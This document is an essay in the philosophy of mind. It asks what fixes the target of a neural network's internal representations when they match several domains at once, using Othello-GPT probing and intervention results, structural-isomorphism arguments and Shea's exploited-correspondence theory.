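# What a neural network's internal structure represents when it matches several things at once

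## The question and its standard example

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then work out the board position from the network's internal states. The experiment has become the standard example in a debate about whether a network that learns only from sequences of symbols can learn to model what the symbols describe. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count it among the most compelling evidence that this is possible in principle.

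The example also raises a narrower question, because the states that match the position also match other things: the colours of the discs (black and white), which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, and much of what determines the legal moves. Through the legal moves, they also match the statistics of the lists the network learned from. If a researcher says that the network models the board, what makes the states about the board rather than one of these other things? The same question arises for any system, living or artificial, whose internal structure matches several things at once. A case is one of target indeterminacy when the facts that someone appeals to fit two or more answers equally well.

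### The game

Two players play Othello on a board of 8 by 8 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Black moves first. To move, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs (along a row, column or diagonal) lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then turns over every disc caught in this way to their own colour. A move that turns nothing over is illegal, and a player without a legal move passes.

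Suppose Black opens with d3. White's disc on d4 lies between Black's discs on d3 and d5, so Black flips it. Black then holds d3, d4, d5 and e4, and White holds only e5. White must therefore flip black discs on a line that ends at e5. White has three legal moves: c3, which flips d4 on the diagonal; c5, which flips d5 along the row; and e3, which flips e4 along the column.

The flipping makes the game a demanding test. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a list of chess moves shows fairly directly where a given piece stands, whereas an Othello disc can change sides repeatedly after it is placed. The four central squares start occupied, and any other square is occupied if its name has appeared in the list, but the colour of its disc depends on every later move that has flipped it.

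### Vehicles, targets and contents

When a network such as Othello-GPT processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A *vehicle* is the internal state or set of states that represents something. In a network, this is usually a pattern of activations. The *target* is the domain that the vehicle stands for, such as the board or the set of legal moves. The *content* is what the vehicle conveys about its target, for example that d4 holds a black disc.

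The choice of target determines what counts as a mistake, and Millière and Buckner stress that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. For example, after Black plays d3, a pattern of activations could match the board on every square except d3, which it leaves empty. The pattern is wrong if it represents the board, but it contains no error if it represents White's legal moves, because they would still be exactly c3, c5 and e3 without the disc on d3.

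One popular family of theories bases representation on similarity of structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a *structural correspondence* as a mapping from internal vehicles to external items in which the pattern of relations among the vehicles preserves a pattern of relations among the items. In the simplest case, a mapping f preserves a relation R among vehicles if, whenever R holds between vehicles a and b, a matching relation S holds between f(a) and f(b). R and S need not be the same kind of relation. For example, closeness between two activation patterns can correspond to closeness on a board or to similarity between colours.

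Othello-GPT is an almost literal example. Researchers find the board in its activations using classifiers that give each square a direction in activation space. When Beckmann and Queloz projected these directions onto two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to one another and the rows and columns formed rough lines, much as they do on the board. But they did not test whether the network relies on this layout, and Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of the grid even in a network with random weights.

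### Probes and interventions

These small classifiers are called *probes*, and researchers train them to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record with the true answer, such as "d4 is black". The researcher then trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The sign of the result gives the answer. When a square has three possible states, the probe computes three such sums and picks the largest. A non-linear probe adds a layer of processing between the activations and the answer, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can.

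A powerful probe may compute a property itself, leading the researcher to wrongly credit the network with representing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the first Othello-GPT results. A probe may also detect a correlate of the property it is meant to find. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect people in general if the contrasting examples contain no people.

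Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw score means little unless it is compared with two reference points. The floor F is the best score obtainable from a declared set of simple inputs, and the ceiling C is the best score obtainable from everything the network received. If R is the probe's score, then U = (R − F) / (C − F) is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovers. For Othello the ceiling is perfect accuracy, because the list of moves determines the position, the owner of every disc and the set of legal moves. Since all this information was already in the input, a probe's success can show at most that the network has kept it and put it into a form the probe can use.

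A good score also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe detects. To test this, researchers make an *intervention*, deliberately changing the activations in the middle of a computation to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner connect the two methods to two conditions that naturalistic theories of representation largely agree on. A vehicle must carry information about what it represents, which probes test, and that information must guide the system's later processing and behaviour, which interventions test.

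### What Li and colleagues found

Othello-GPT has eight layers, each of which produces 512 activations for every move in the list. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. A game is a sequence of these tokens, and Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next token from the ones before it. The tokens carried no information about where the squares are or which are neighbours. They trained one version on championship games, of which they had collected about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

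The top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained without a quarter of the game tree did almost as well, which rules out simple recall of past games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did better than this, but not much better on the trained network than on an untrained one. On the synthetic version their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with 27 to 29% with random weights. The error rate of non-linear probes fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, but stayed near 26% with random weights. This partly answers the worry that the probe computes the board state itself, since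 the same kind of probe achieved little on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear form, though other researchers later succeeded with linear probes by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours".

For the interventions, they took a partial game, chose a square and a new state for it, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board. Each adjustment followed the rule

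x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They adjusted only the activations at the latest move. A change at a single layer tended not to last, because later layers also draw on unaltered activations and could restore the original disc. So they began at the fourth layer and repeated the adjustment at every layer above it.

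The position after Black's d3 shows what such a change should do. If d4 were white instead of black, White's legal moves would change from c3, c5 and e3 to c5, d2, d6, e3 and f4. If the network's predictions depend on the altered activations, it should stop predicting c3 and start predicting d2, d6 and f4; otherwise its predictions should stay the same. Li and colleagues tested 2,000 cases of this kind. In each, they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal squares among them plus the legal squares missing from them. On 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On the other 1,000, which no legal game can reach, like the position with a white d4, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

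Beckmann and Queloz retell Kenneth Li's analogy for this result. A crow sits outside a window while two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many games it begins to call out legal moves too. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, arranged in a grid that shows the state of their game. When they rearrange some of the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only on the rearranged board. The crow therefore seems to be doing more than repeating sounds. But the friends can't tell from a single look at the grid whether one kind of seed stands for black discs or for the discs of the player about to move.

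The experiment leaves the same question open. In the example it is White's turn, so changing the disc on d4 from black to white also changes it from the opponent's to the mover's. The measure of success was the set of legal moves, which changes with both the disc's color and its owner.

### Four candidate targets

The activations could therefore represent any of at least four domains. The table shows what the content would be for each after Black plays d3.

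| Candidate target | Content after Black's d3, with White to move |
|---|---|
| Absolute colour | d4 is black |
| Relative ownership | d4 is "yours", that is, it belongs to the opponent of the player to move |
| Legal moves | c3, c5 and e3 are legal, and no other square is |
| Token statistics | In the training lists, the token d3 in first place precedes c3, c5 or e3, each with a certain frequency |

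Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate colour into ownership and back, and the legal moves follow from either. In random games, the move statistics closely follow which moves are legal. In championship games, they also depend on which moves experts prefer, and that difference shows up inside the network. Li and colleagues altered the squares of a position one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that make the move legal, while in the network trained on championship games, many others mattered too.

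On the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises from earlier work, the network first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to predict the legal moves. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a distinction that fits this account, between the system that an internal model tracks and the property of that system that the model helps to predict. Here the system would be the game, and the property would be the legality of the next move. Yet researchers can look for both in the same activations. At layer 5, *From States to Dynamics* fits one family of linear probes for the contents of each square and another for whether a candidate move is legal and, if not, which rule it breaks.

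The board-state probes in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) use the labels "empty", "theirs" and "mine", so they test for ownership. There are also probes for legality at the same layer, so finding the board there does not by itself show that the board has priority over legality.

Two doubts about such findings are easy to confuse. The first is that matches mean nothing, because with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, someone can find a structural correspondence between almost any two things. Williams imagines that distances among the states of a frog's brain mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, which would not help explain how the frog survives. This doubt applies only weakly to Othello-GPT, because the same probes did poorly when the network had random weights, and changing the activations changed the network's predictions to fit the altered board.

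The other doubt, the subject here, remains even when every match is genuine. A system may match one structure only because it matches another, and the second match may be the one that explains its behaviour. Williams illustrates this with a language model whose states mirror the similarities among colours. The model may be using only the statistics of colour words, which mirror the same similarities. In Othello-GPT, the discs' colours, their ownership, the legal moves and the statistics of the move lists all constrain one another, so a match with any of them brings at least a partial match with the rest. More evidence that the match with the board is no accident would not remove this doubt. To favour the board over its rivals, a researcher needs a further fact about the network's computation, the task it learned or the purposes of the people who interpret it.

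## The view that structure alone fixes content, up to isomorphism

The simplest theory of content holds that a set of vehicles represents whatever shares its structure, with no further fact needed. If several domains share that structure, the vehicles represent only what those domains have in common. This view is appealing for a system such as Othello-GPT because a researcher could find out what the network represents by comparing patterns, without first settling what the network is for or who gets to interpret it. It would also explain how a network that has received only lists of moves could represent a board. Its weakness is that sameness of structure leaves some things open, which simple mathematics can identify.

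### What an isomorphism leaves open

A structure, in the mathematical sense, is a set of items together with one or more relations among them. Let V be a set of vehicles with a relation R, and let D be a domain with a relation S. A function f from V to D is an *isomorphism* if it pairs each vehicle with a different item of D, leaves no item of D out, and meets the condition

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

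for all vehicles a and b. If there are several relations, the condition must hold for each. The words "if and only if" make this stricter than a structural correspondence in general, which only has to carry relations from the vehicles over to the domain. A looser mapping of that kind is a *homomorphism*, and it may send several vehicles to the same item.

Now suppose that f is an isomorphism from V to a domain D1, and that g is an isomorphism from D1 to a second domain D2, whose relation is T. Applying f and then g gives

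R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)) if and only if T(g(f(a)), g(f(b))).

So V is also isomorphic to D2. It fits D2 exactly as well as it fits D1, and measuring the fit more precisely cannot give us a reason to choose one over the other.

Colour and ownership in Othello are an example. Let each item be a position together with the player whose turn it is, and let two items be related when a legal move leads from the first to the second. Because each item includes the turn, descriptions by colour and by ownership can be translated into each other without loss. The translation also preserves which items are related by legal moves, so the two domains are isomorphic, and vehicles that match one also match the other.

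Different positions in Othello can share the same set of legal moves. For example, White has the same three legal replies whether Black opens with d3 or c4. Vehicles that distinguish these two positions are isomorphic to the positions but not to the sets of legal moves. The structural view can therefore tell some candidate contents apart, provided that its defenders require isomorphism. If they accept homomorphism instead, the same vehicles fit both domains.

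A second argument applies even after the domain is settled. An *automorphism* is an isomorphism from a domain to itself. If f is an isomorphism from V to D and h is an automorphism of D, then applying f and then h gives another isomorphism from V to D. The first mapping pairs a vehicle v with f(v), and the second pairs it with h(f(v)). Unless these are the same item, the fit does not determine which one the vehicle stands for. The argument does not apply to domains whose only automorphism is the identity, which leaves every item in place. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in order of size are an example, since any reshuffling breaks the order. The Othello board has other automorphisms, so the argument does apply to it.

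### Turning the Othello board

A square has eight symmetries: the identity, three rotations and four reflections. All eight map straight lines to straight lines, so they preserve the rule for flipping discs. An automorphism of the game must also preserve the starting position, in which each colour holds two diagonally opposite squares of the central four. The two quarter-turns and the left-right and top-bottom reflections swap the colours. The other four symmetries leave the colours unchanged and permute Black's four legal first moves.

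| Symmetry | c4 goes to | d3 goes to | e6 goes to | f5 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | c4 | d3 | e6 | f5 |
| Half-turn | f5 | e6 | d3 | c4 |
| Reflection in the diagonal a1–h8 | d3 | c4 | f5 | e6 |
| Reflection in the diagonal a8–h1 | e6 | f5 | c4 | d3 |

Rotating every move in a legal game by 180 degrees also produces a legal game. For example, d3 followed by c3 becomes e6 followed by f6. If players choose uniformly at random among their legal moves, the rotated game is exactly as likely as the original. The two could differ in likelihood in a collection of expert games, but only if the experts preferred one opening to its symmetric versions.

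Suppose a perfect mapping pairs the network's state after the token d3 with the position that has a black disc on d3. Combining it with the half-turn gives a second perfect mapping, which pairs the same state with the position that has a disc on e6. Both preserve every relation of adjacency, alignment and succession, but they differ on which states count as mistakes. If a game opens with d3 and the network enters the state it normally enters after e6, it misrepresents the board under the first mapping but represents it correctly under the second, where its usual state after d3 would have been the mistake. If fit is the only evidence, we can't tell which mapping is right. This is awkward for a theory of representation, given how much weight Millière and Buckner put on the possibility of error.

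These four symmetries leave only limited ambiguity. They sort the 64 squares into 20 groups, with two squares in each group on the long diagonals and four in every other group. Structure therefore narrows the candidates for a vehicle from 64 squares to four or two. For example, a vehicle for a1 could also stand for h8, but not for a8 or d3.

The network's inputs are names of squares, and the token d3 appears in a list because a player or program put a disc on d3. One can therefore easily break the tie by requiring the mapping to pair the state after the opening token d3 with the position that has a disc on d3. This single requirement is enough because every symmetry except the identity moves all four opening squares.

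It is harder to say whether this adds something other than structure. For Othello-GPT, the token d3 is one of 60 arbitrary codes. A defender of the structural view can add the tokens to the structure, with relations such as "this token can follow that one". But the symmetries then shuffle the tokens along with the squares, so that the token d3 goes with the square e6 and the token c3 with f6, and the tie returns. The fact that a particular token names a particular square breaks the tie, and that fact comes from the conventions for recording games. The defender can enlarge the structure again to include real boards and the people who keep the records, until no symmetry remains. But the relation that now separates the candidates is naming, or perhaps causation, and the defender must appeal to something other than sameness of pattern to explain why that relation matters to content when countless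 others do not.

A defender might also accept this ambiguity. Two people who face each other across an unlettered board see it half a turn apart, but they don't disagree about anything that matters to the game. Perhaps the network's state likewise has no content that distinguishes d3 from e6. This reply is reasonable for turned boards, where the candidates differ only in their labels. It is much harder to accept when the candidates differ in kind, as colour and ownership do, or the world and the statistics of text.

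### Cummins: isomorphism for content, function for the target

The philosopher Robert Cummins defended a version of the view in which structure has less to determine. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) distinguishes what a representation is true of, its content, from what a system applies it to on a particular occasion, its target. His example is a chess program in an endgame with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The program stores a position as a matrix with one entry for each square. To evaluate a move of its own king, it needs a matrix for the resulting position, P2. It instead builds a matrix for a different position, P3, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects the move. The matrix has P2 as its target and P3 as its content, and the error is the mismatch between them. Targets in this sense are particular states of affairs, such as one chess position,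 rather than whole domains.

A representation's target depends on its function. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, whose value the rest of the program uses as the position on the board. Any matrix the program assigns to this variable has the current position as its target, whatever position the matrix depicts. Cummins uses the term *intender* for a mechanism whose function is to represent a particular target. The visual system may be a natural example. If its function is to represent the layout of nearby objects, the target of whatever it produces is the actual layout at that moment.

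Content, by contrast, depends on isomorphism. Cummins holds that it is intrinsic to a representation, independent of its causal role and of how the system uses it. One reason is that if the same facts settled both what the matrix depicts and what it is for, the two could never differ, and error would be impossible. He thinks causal theories have this problem. If a horse sometimes causes the mental state that cows usually cause, a causal theorist has to explain why the state doesn't mean "cow or horse", which would make it correct about the horse. His other reason is that cognitive scientists explain inference and planning by appeal to representations, so defining representation in terms of inference or planning would be circular.

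Ruth Millikan's theory, which ties content to biological purpose, has a similar division of labour. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea describes isomorphism as the theory's basic representing relation and purpose as having the subsidiary role of accounting for error. Shea asks whether the isomorphism then explains anything substantive.

The division does help with another difficulty, which is that isomorphism is symmetric. If the network's states are isomorphic to Othello positions, the positions are isomorphic to the states, yet nobody thinks that an Othello board represents a network. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant describes how philosophers of science who rely on similarity usually deal with this. A model of a simple pendulum resembles every simple pendulum, so it *potentially* represents all of them. It actually represents one only when a user or some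 causal mechanism picks out that resemblance. On this account, it is not a problem for a structure to have many potential targets.

But structure alone then no longer determines what a layer of Othello-GPT represents. The layer's target is the board if its job is to keep track of the discs, or the legal moves if its job is to work out which moves are legal. No programmer gave the network a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, so researchers have to establish the layer's job in another way, and they can't do it by finding a better isomorphism.

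A theory of targets does not remove the symmetry problem from content either. Chess without pawns or castling has the same rules in all eight orientations of the board, so a matrix for the mirror image of P2 is isomorphic to P2. If isomorphism alone fixes content, that matrix is true of P2, even though a program that relied on it would move its pieces to the wrong squares. Cummins can count this as an error only if the rows and columns of the matrix are tied to particular rows and columns of the board, much as the Othello tokens are tied to squares.

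### Søgaard: language models and the world

Anders Søgaard argued in 2022 and 2023 papers that models trained only on text can gain content about the world through structural similarity to it. He restates the argument in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) and weighs it against its rivals. The similarity is second-order, meaning that a language model's vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "car" lie in an arrangement like that of the things themselves, even if the vector for "dog" has nothing in common with a dog.

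The main evidence comes from attempts to align one set of vectors with another. Suppose an English model and a German model each assign a vector to every word. If the two arrangements were isomorphic, a few known translations would be enough to align them, and the alignment would give the remaining translations. Researchers first built word-by-word dictionaries in roughly this way, from a few dozen pairs such as numerals or loan words. Later they did it without any pairs, by training one network to imitate the genuine vectors and a second to tell the imitations from the genuine ones, until the second no longer could. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only syntax and the inferential relations among words.

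The step is open to doubt, because two systems that contained only relations among words might still match if English and German speakers use their words in similar patterns. Alignment with images is better evidence. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) compared language models with fourteen vision models from three families, using words and pictures from the same catalogue of images. The models had different designs and training tasks and were trained on separate data, but Søgaard reports that their vectors were similar enough to align with very little supervision.

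These results weaken the argument from automorphisms. If a vocabulary were as symmetrical as an Othello board, a procedure without known pairs could not choose among equally good alignments. The fact that such a procedure can work suggests that the arrangement of words is irregular and that one alignment usually fits better than the rest. The results do not weaken the argument from isomorphic domains, because the vectors of a language model match those of German words, of images and, to some degree, of recorded brain activity, and these also match one another. Søgaard calls a match with another representation of the world *weak* referential semantics and reference to the world itself *strong*, and he claims empirical support only for the weak kind.

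In addition to similarity, he requires the model to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success, which makes it an exploited correspondence. He also allows that outside causes, such as the history of a name, fix some references. Like Cummins, he therefore treats structure as only part of what determines content.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that perception gives people knowledge of the physical world's structure but not its intrinsic character. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that a claim to know only structure is almost empty. Williams cites this reply as an early example of the worry that isomorphisms are trivial.

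Newman's point has a short proof. Let D be any set with as many members as the set of vehicles V, and let f be any one-to-one pairing of V with D. We can define a relation S on D that holds between two items exactly when the relation R holds between the vehicles paired with them. By construction, f is then an isomorphism. So someone who claims only that *some* relation on D has the structure of R conveys nothing about D except how many members it has. For example, 64 vehicles, one for each Othello square, can be paired at random with 64 books. If we call two books "neighbours" exactly when their vehicles correspond to adjacent squares, the books have the same structure under this relation as the vehicles have under adjacency.

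Most people will feel that the bookshelf is a cheat, because nothing about the books makes any two of them neighbours. The usual reply is therefore that only natural or objective relations count, such as distance, order in time or cause and effect, which hold whether or not anyone has paired the items with something else. Alistair Isaac defended a version of this reply in 2013, based on objective similarity. Restricting the relations in this way makes a chance match much less likely. There are about 10^89 ways to pair 64 vehicles with 64 items, but a symmetric relation among 64 items can take 2^2016 forms, or about 10^607. Someone who fixes one relation in advance and draws another at random therefore has less than one chance in 10^500 of finding any pairing that makes them match.

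Søgaard's version of the reply has three parts. First, the measure of closeness between vectors is fixed in advance as the cosine of the angle between them, x · y / (|x| |y|). Second, the models are at best homomorphic to the world rather than isomorphic. Third, the relations in a world model are interpretable ones, such as distance in space or being a kind of something.

Only the third part, the restriction on relations in the world, rules out the bookshelf. Fixing the cosine measure settles the relation among the vehicles, but Newman's construction leaves that relation unchanged and defines a matching one in the world. Weakening the requirement to homomorphism does not help either, because every isomorphism is also a homomorphism. And if "interpretable" means interpretable by people, the restriction depends on an interpreter, which the structural view was supposed to do without.

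Even if the restriction succeeds, it removes only the indeterminacy that comes from invented relations, and with it the charge that every structure trivially represents every other of the same size. Chance matches between real relations remain. The brain states of Williams's frog happen to mirror the distances among asteroids, and the restriction allows this match because distance is about as natural as a relation can be. More importantly, the restriction has almost no effect on the disputed cases. Which discs are black and which belong to the player to move are both objective matters, as are the similarities among colours and how often people use colour words together. The half-turn of the Othello board preserves adjacency and straight lines, which are both perfectly natural.

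A stronger version of the view would rank the remaining candidates by naturalness and take the most natural one as the content. This could decide between colour and ownership if being black is a more natural property than belonging to the player to move. It still could not choose between mappings that differ only by an automorphism, because the domain and its relations are the same on both. It would also assign the same content to any two networks whose states are isomorphic to the board, however differently they compute their moves.

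In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that language models have representations, and they think these models meet the structural condition. But they note that several networks of physical properties could share one structure, which would leave open which one a mental state refers to. They conclude that structural conditions need to be combined with others.

### Rotated and scrambled worlds

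An experiment in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) is close to a practical version of the argument from automorphisms. Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model trained only on text could connect a whole family of words to something outside ordinary text after seeing just a few of the connections. They used four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

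Patel and Pavlick used three families of words. For six spatial terms, such as "left" and "top", and eight compass directions, the "world" was a grid of zeros with a single 1, and the answer depended on the position of the 1. For colours, it was three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The 367 named colours came from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, in which Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had compared colour terms in language models with perceived colour. Patel and Pavlick put worked examples into the prompt and asked for the next answer, without further training.

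Tables of colour codes are common on the web, so a model could have memorised them. To test for this, the researchers repeated the tests in altered worlds. In the rotated worlds, they turned the compass or the space of colour codes by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and for spatial terms they swapped pairs such as left and right. The names then stood for the wrong things but kept their relations to one another. In the scrambled worlds, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed those relations. A model that had only memorised the true pairings should do well only in the original world. A model that relies on the relations should do equally well in the rotated worlds but badly in the scrambled ones.

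One task tested familiar words on new grids, after 20 examples. The other tested words left out of the prompt, such as "south" and "west" after examples of "north" and "east", or shades of blue after a prompt of mostly reds. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct, next to the score for guessing at random within the family of words.

| Task | Original | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing |
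|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, spatial terms | 45 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| New grids, compass directions | 43 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Unseen words, spatial terms | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Unseen words, compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Unseen words, colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |

Rotation made almost no difference. The clearest exception was for compass directions on new grids, where it lowered GPT-3's score from 88% to 76% when Patel and Pavlick accepted any of the model's three most likely answers. The GPT-2 models stayed close to chance on spatial terms and compass directions. Scoring was lenient in that part of a colour's name counted as correct, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". The paper also reports inconsistent results for colours, with more than 40% in the text but 23% in the table. However, wrong answers were often close to the right colour. The average distance between the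 colour GPT-3 named and the true one was 96 units in the space of colour codes, compared with 175 for a random colour name.

The scrambled scores for unseen words are weak evidence, because a scrambled prompt gives no information about the missing names and any system would have to guess. The important comparison is between the original and rotated worlds. Patel and Pavlick take it as evidence that GPT-3 had learned the relations among these words from text and could map them onto a new space. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise attribute the results to a stable conceptual space.

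This result is evidence both for and against the structural view. It supports the claim that text can teach a model the structure of a domain it has never encountered. But a quarter-turn is an automorphism of the compass, and GPT-3 did about as well with "north" pointing east as with "north" pointing up. The relations it had learned fitted either arrangement, and the examples in the prompt determined which one applied, just as a single token determines the orientation of the Othello board. Patel and Pavlick also examined only the model's answers, not its activations, so they did not identify the vehicles whose structure produced those answers.

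These scores describe models that are several generations old. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers have since reported promising results for colour, taste, touch, smell and sound with more recent models. Such work tests how well a model captures the features of a perceptual domain. It does not test whether the model represents the original domain or a rotated copy. The two are isomorphic, so a model that captured every relation among the colours would fit both equally well.

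## The view that successful use picks out the target

If a set of vehicles fits a domain and its rotated copy equally well, something other than fit must determine which one the vehicles represent. One proposal is that use determines it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the idea with maps. Under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London had a structural correspondence with the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the colonial Survey of India mapped the country. The survey created a correspondence that people could use, because distances on paper, which a reader can easily compare, matched distances on the ground, which mattered to the government.

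Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism can help to fix content only if a system uses it. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended a related view in 2017, and Williams applies Shea's version to language models. They share the idea that a set of vehicles matches many domains, and that its target is the domain whose match with the vehicles explains the system's success at its task. Such a match is an *exploited correspondence*, and it must meet one condition on the vehicles and another on the domain.

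### Sensitivity to the internal relation

Suppose the neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in hue, and under some mapping these differences mirror a relation among nearby objects. The hues still represent nothing, because no process in the brain takes the colour difference between two neurons as its input. Shea uses this example to motivate the requirement that a system's later processing be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. The same relation between different pairs of vehicles should have the same kind of effect, and if the relation comes in degrees, the effect should vary with the degree.

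An imaginary car, which Shea borrows from Cummins, meets the condition. Inside the car, a pin runs along a slit in a card and turns the wheels to the right when the slit veers right. As the car rolls forward, its axle pulls the card past the pin, so a given distance along the track always corresponds to a given distance along the card. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets through without touching the sides. The car cannot sense where it is after the start, so it depends on distances along the card to stand in for distances along the track. If a sensor continuously detected the car's position and moved the pin to the correct place, the card would match the track just as well, but the car would no longer be exploiting the match between the two sets of distances.

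Honeybees show that a system can leave an obvious correspondence unused. A bee's dance indicates the direction of nectar, and the differences between dances mirror the differences between directions. But a bee that watches a dance follows it without comparing it with others, so it doesn't use the match between the two sets of differences.

This condition is harder to establish for a neural network, because most interventions change single vehicles rather than the relations between them. Williams's best example is an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on language models that name capital cities. They extracted the vector that a model added on the way from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it while the model was processing other countries. The same vector could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the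 model's later processing depends on the offset between two points as well as the points themselves.

The interventions on Othello-GPT by Li and colleagues show that later layers respond to the activations for a given square, but not that they respond to relations among the activations for different squares, such as how close their directions are. This matters under the stricter of two definitions of structural representation that Artiga (2026) distinguishes in *Understanding Structural Representations*. On the looser definition, a structural representation is a set of vehicles (here, activations) that a system uses successfully because of a structural correspondence. The stricter definition also requires the system to use the relations among the vehicles, as a traveller from Paris to Berlin uses the distances between dots on a map and not just the fact that each dot stands for a city.

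Artiga shows that the loose definition requires very little. Some crickets have hearing cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell is either on or off, and fires 50 times faster when on. If ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise, "fires 50 times faster" corresponds to "has 20,000 times the frequency". The cricket escapes because the cell is on at the right moments, so this simple detector would count as a structural representation under the loose definition. It fails the stricter definition because the cricket does not use the relation between on and off. Artiga doubts that tightening the definition will help those who want structural representations to be a special kind, since the explanation may then come from the added requirements. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* argues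 instead that Shea's definition is too strict, because a relation among vehicles can mirror a relation in the world without itself carrying content.

This dispute is about which systems have structural representations. It matters less for deciding which target a vehicle has, because Shea gives a parallel account of vehicles that merely carry information. A vehicle R carries information about a condition C if C is more likely given R, or P(C | R) > P(C). This requirement is very weak, and Shea strengthens it in the same way, by asking which of these correlations explains success. The states of Othello-GPT may form a map of the board or a set of 64 detectors, one for each square. Either way, proponents of the view have to say whether the states are about discs.

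### Success that depends on the match

The condition on the domain excludes Williams's asteroids. Even if processing in the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances among its states, the frog would catch as many flies as before if the asteroids drifted into a different arrangement. The same test excludes the 64 books that match the Othello board under an invented relation, since reshuffling them would not change the network's predictions. Shea therefore has to ask only whether a relation matters to this system's performance of its task, and does not need a general account of which relations are natural.

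Shea adds that the match must explain success directly. If a match with one domain helps to explain success only through a match with another, the second domain is the target. In his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he compares this with a pair of scales. One object's greater mass directly explains why the scales tipped. Someone could also explain it by mentioning that object's greater volume, but this works only for a listener who knows that larger everyday objects tend to be heavier.

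Putting the parts together, a correspondence between a relation V among vehicles and a relation H among things in the world fixes content if it meets two requirements:

1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and H matters to the system's task.
2. The correspondence plays an unmediated part in explaining how the system performs that task, through the steps of the computation that the vehicles carry out.

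When the relation V holds between two vehicles, it represents the relation H as holding between the two corresponding things. This definition relies heavily on the notion of a task, and a system's task is not obvious from looking at the system.

### What fixes the task

Shea's answer is mostly historical. He defines a *task function* as an outcome that a system produces robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and that one of three processes has stabilised. Natural selection stabilises an outcome when the outcome helps the organisms that produce it leave descendants. Learning stabilises an outcome when feedback from it strengthens the disposition to produce it again. An individual organism's survival stabilises an outcome when the outcome directly helps keep the organism alive to produce it again.

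These processes can produce different task functions. A rat may learn to press a lever that sends electrical stimulation to the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever does nothing for its survival and may reduce its chances of breeding, yet it becomes a task function through learning. The history can also single out one outcome among several. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it will reach again, but only getting the grape does so directly.

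Shea relies on past usefulness because an outcome that is only likely to be useful in the future cannot have caused the present behaviour, and because too many outcomes could be useful in some circumstances. He allows that a designer's intentions can give an artefact a task, but those intentions already have content, so they can't help explain where content comes from.

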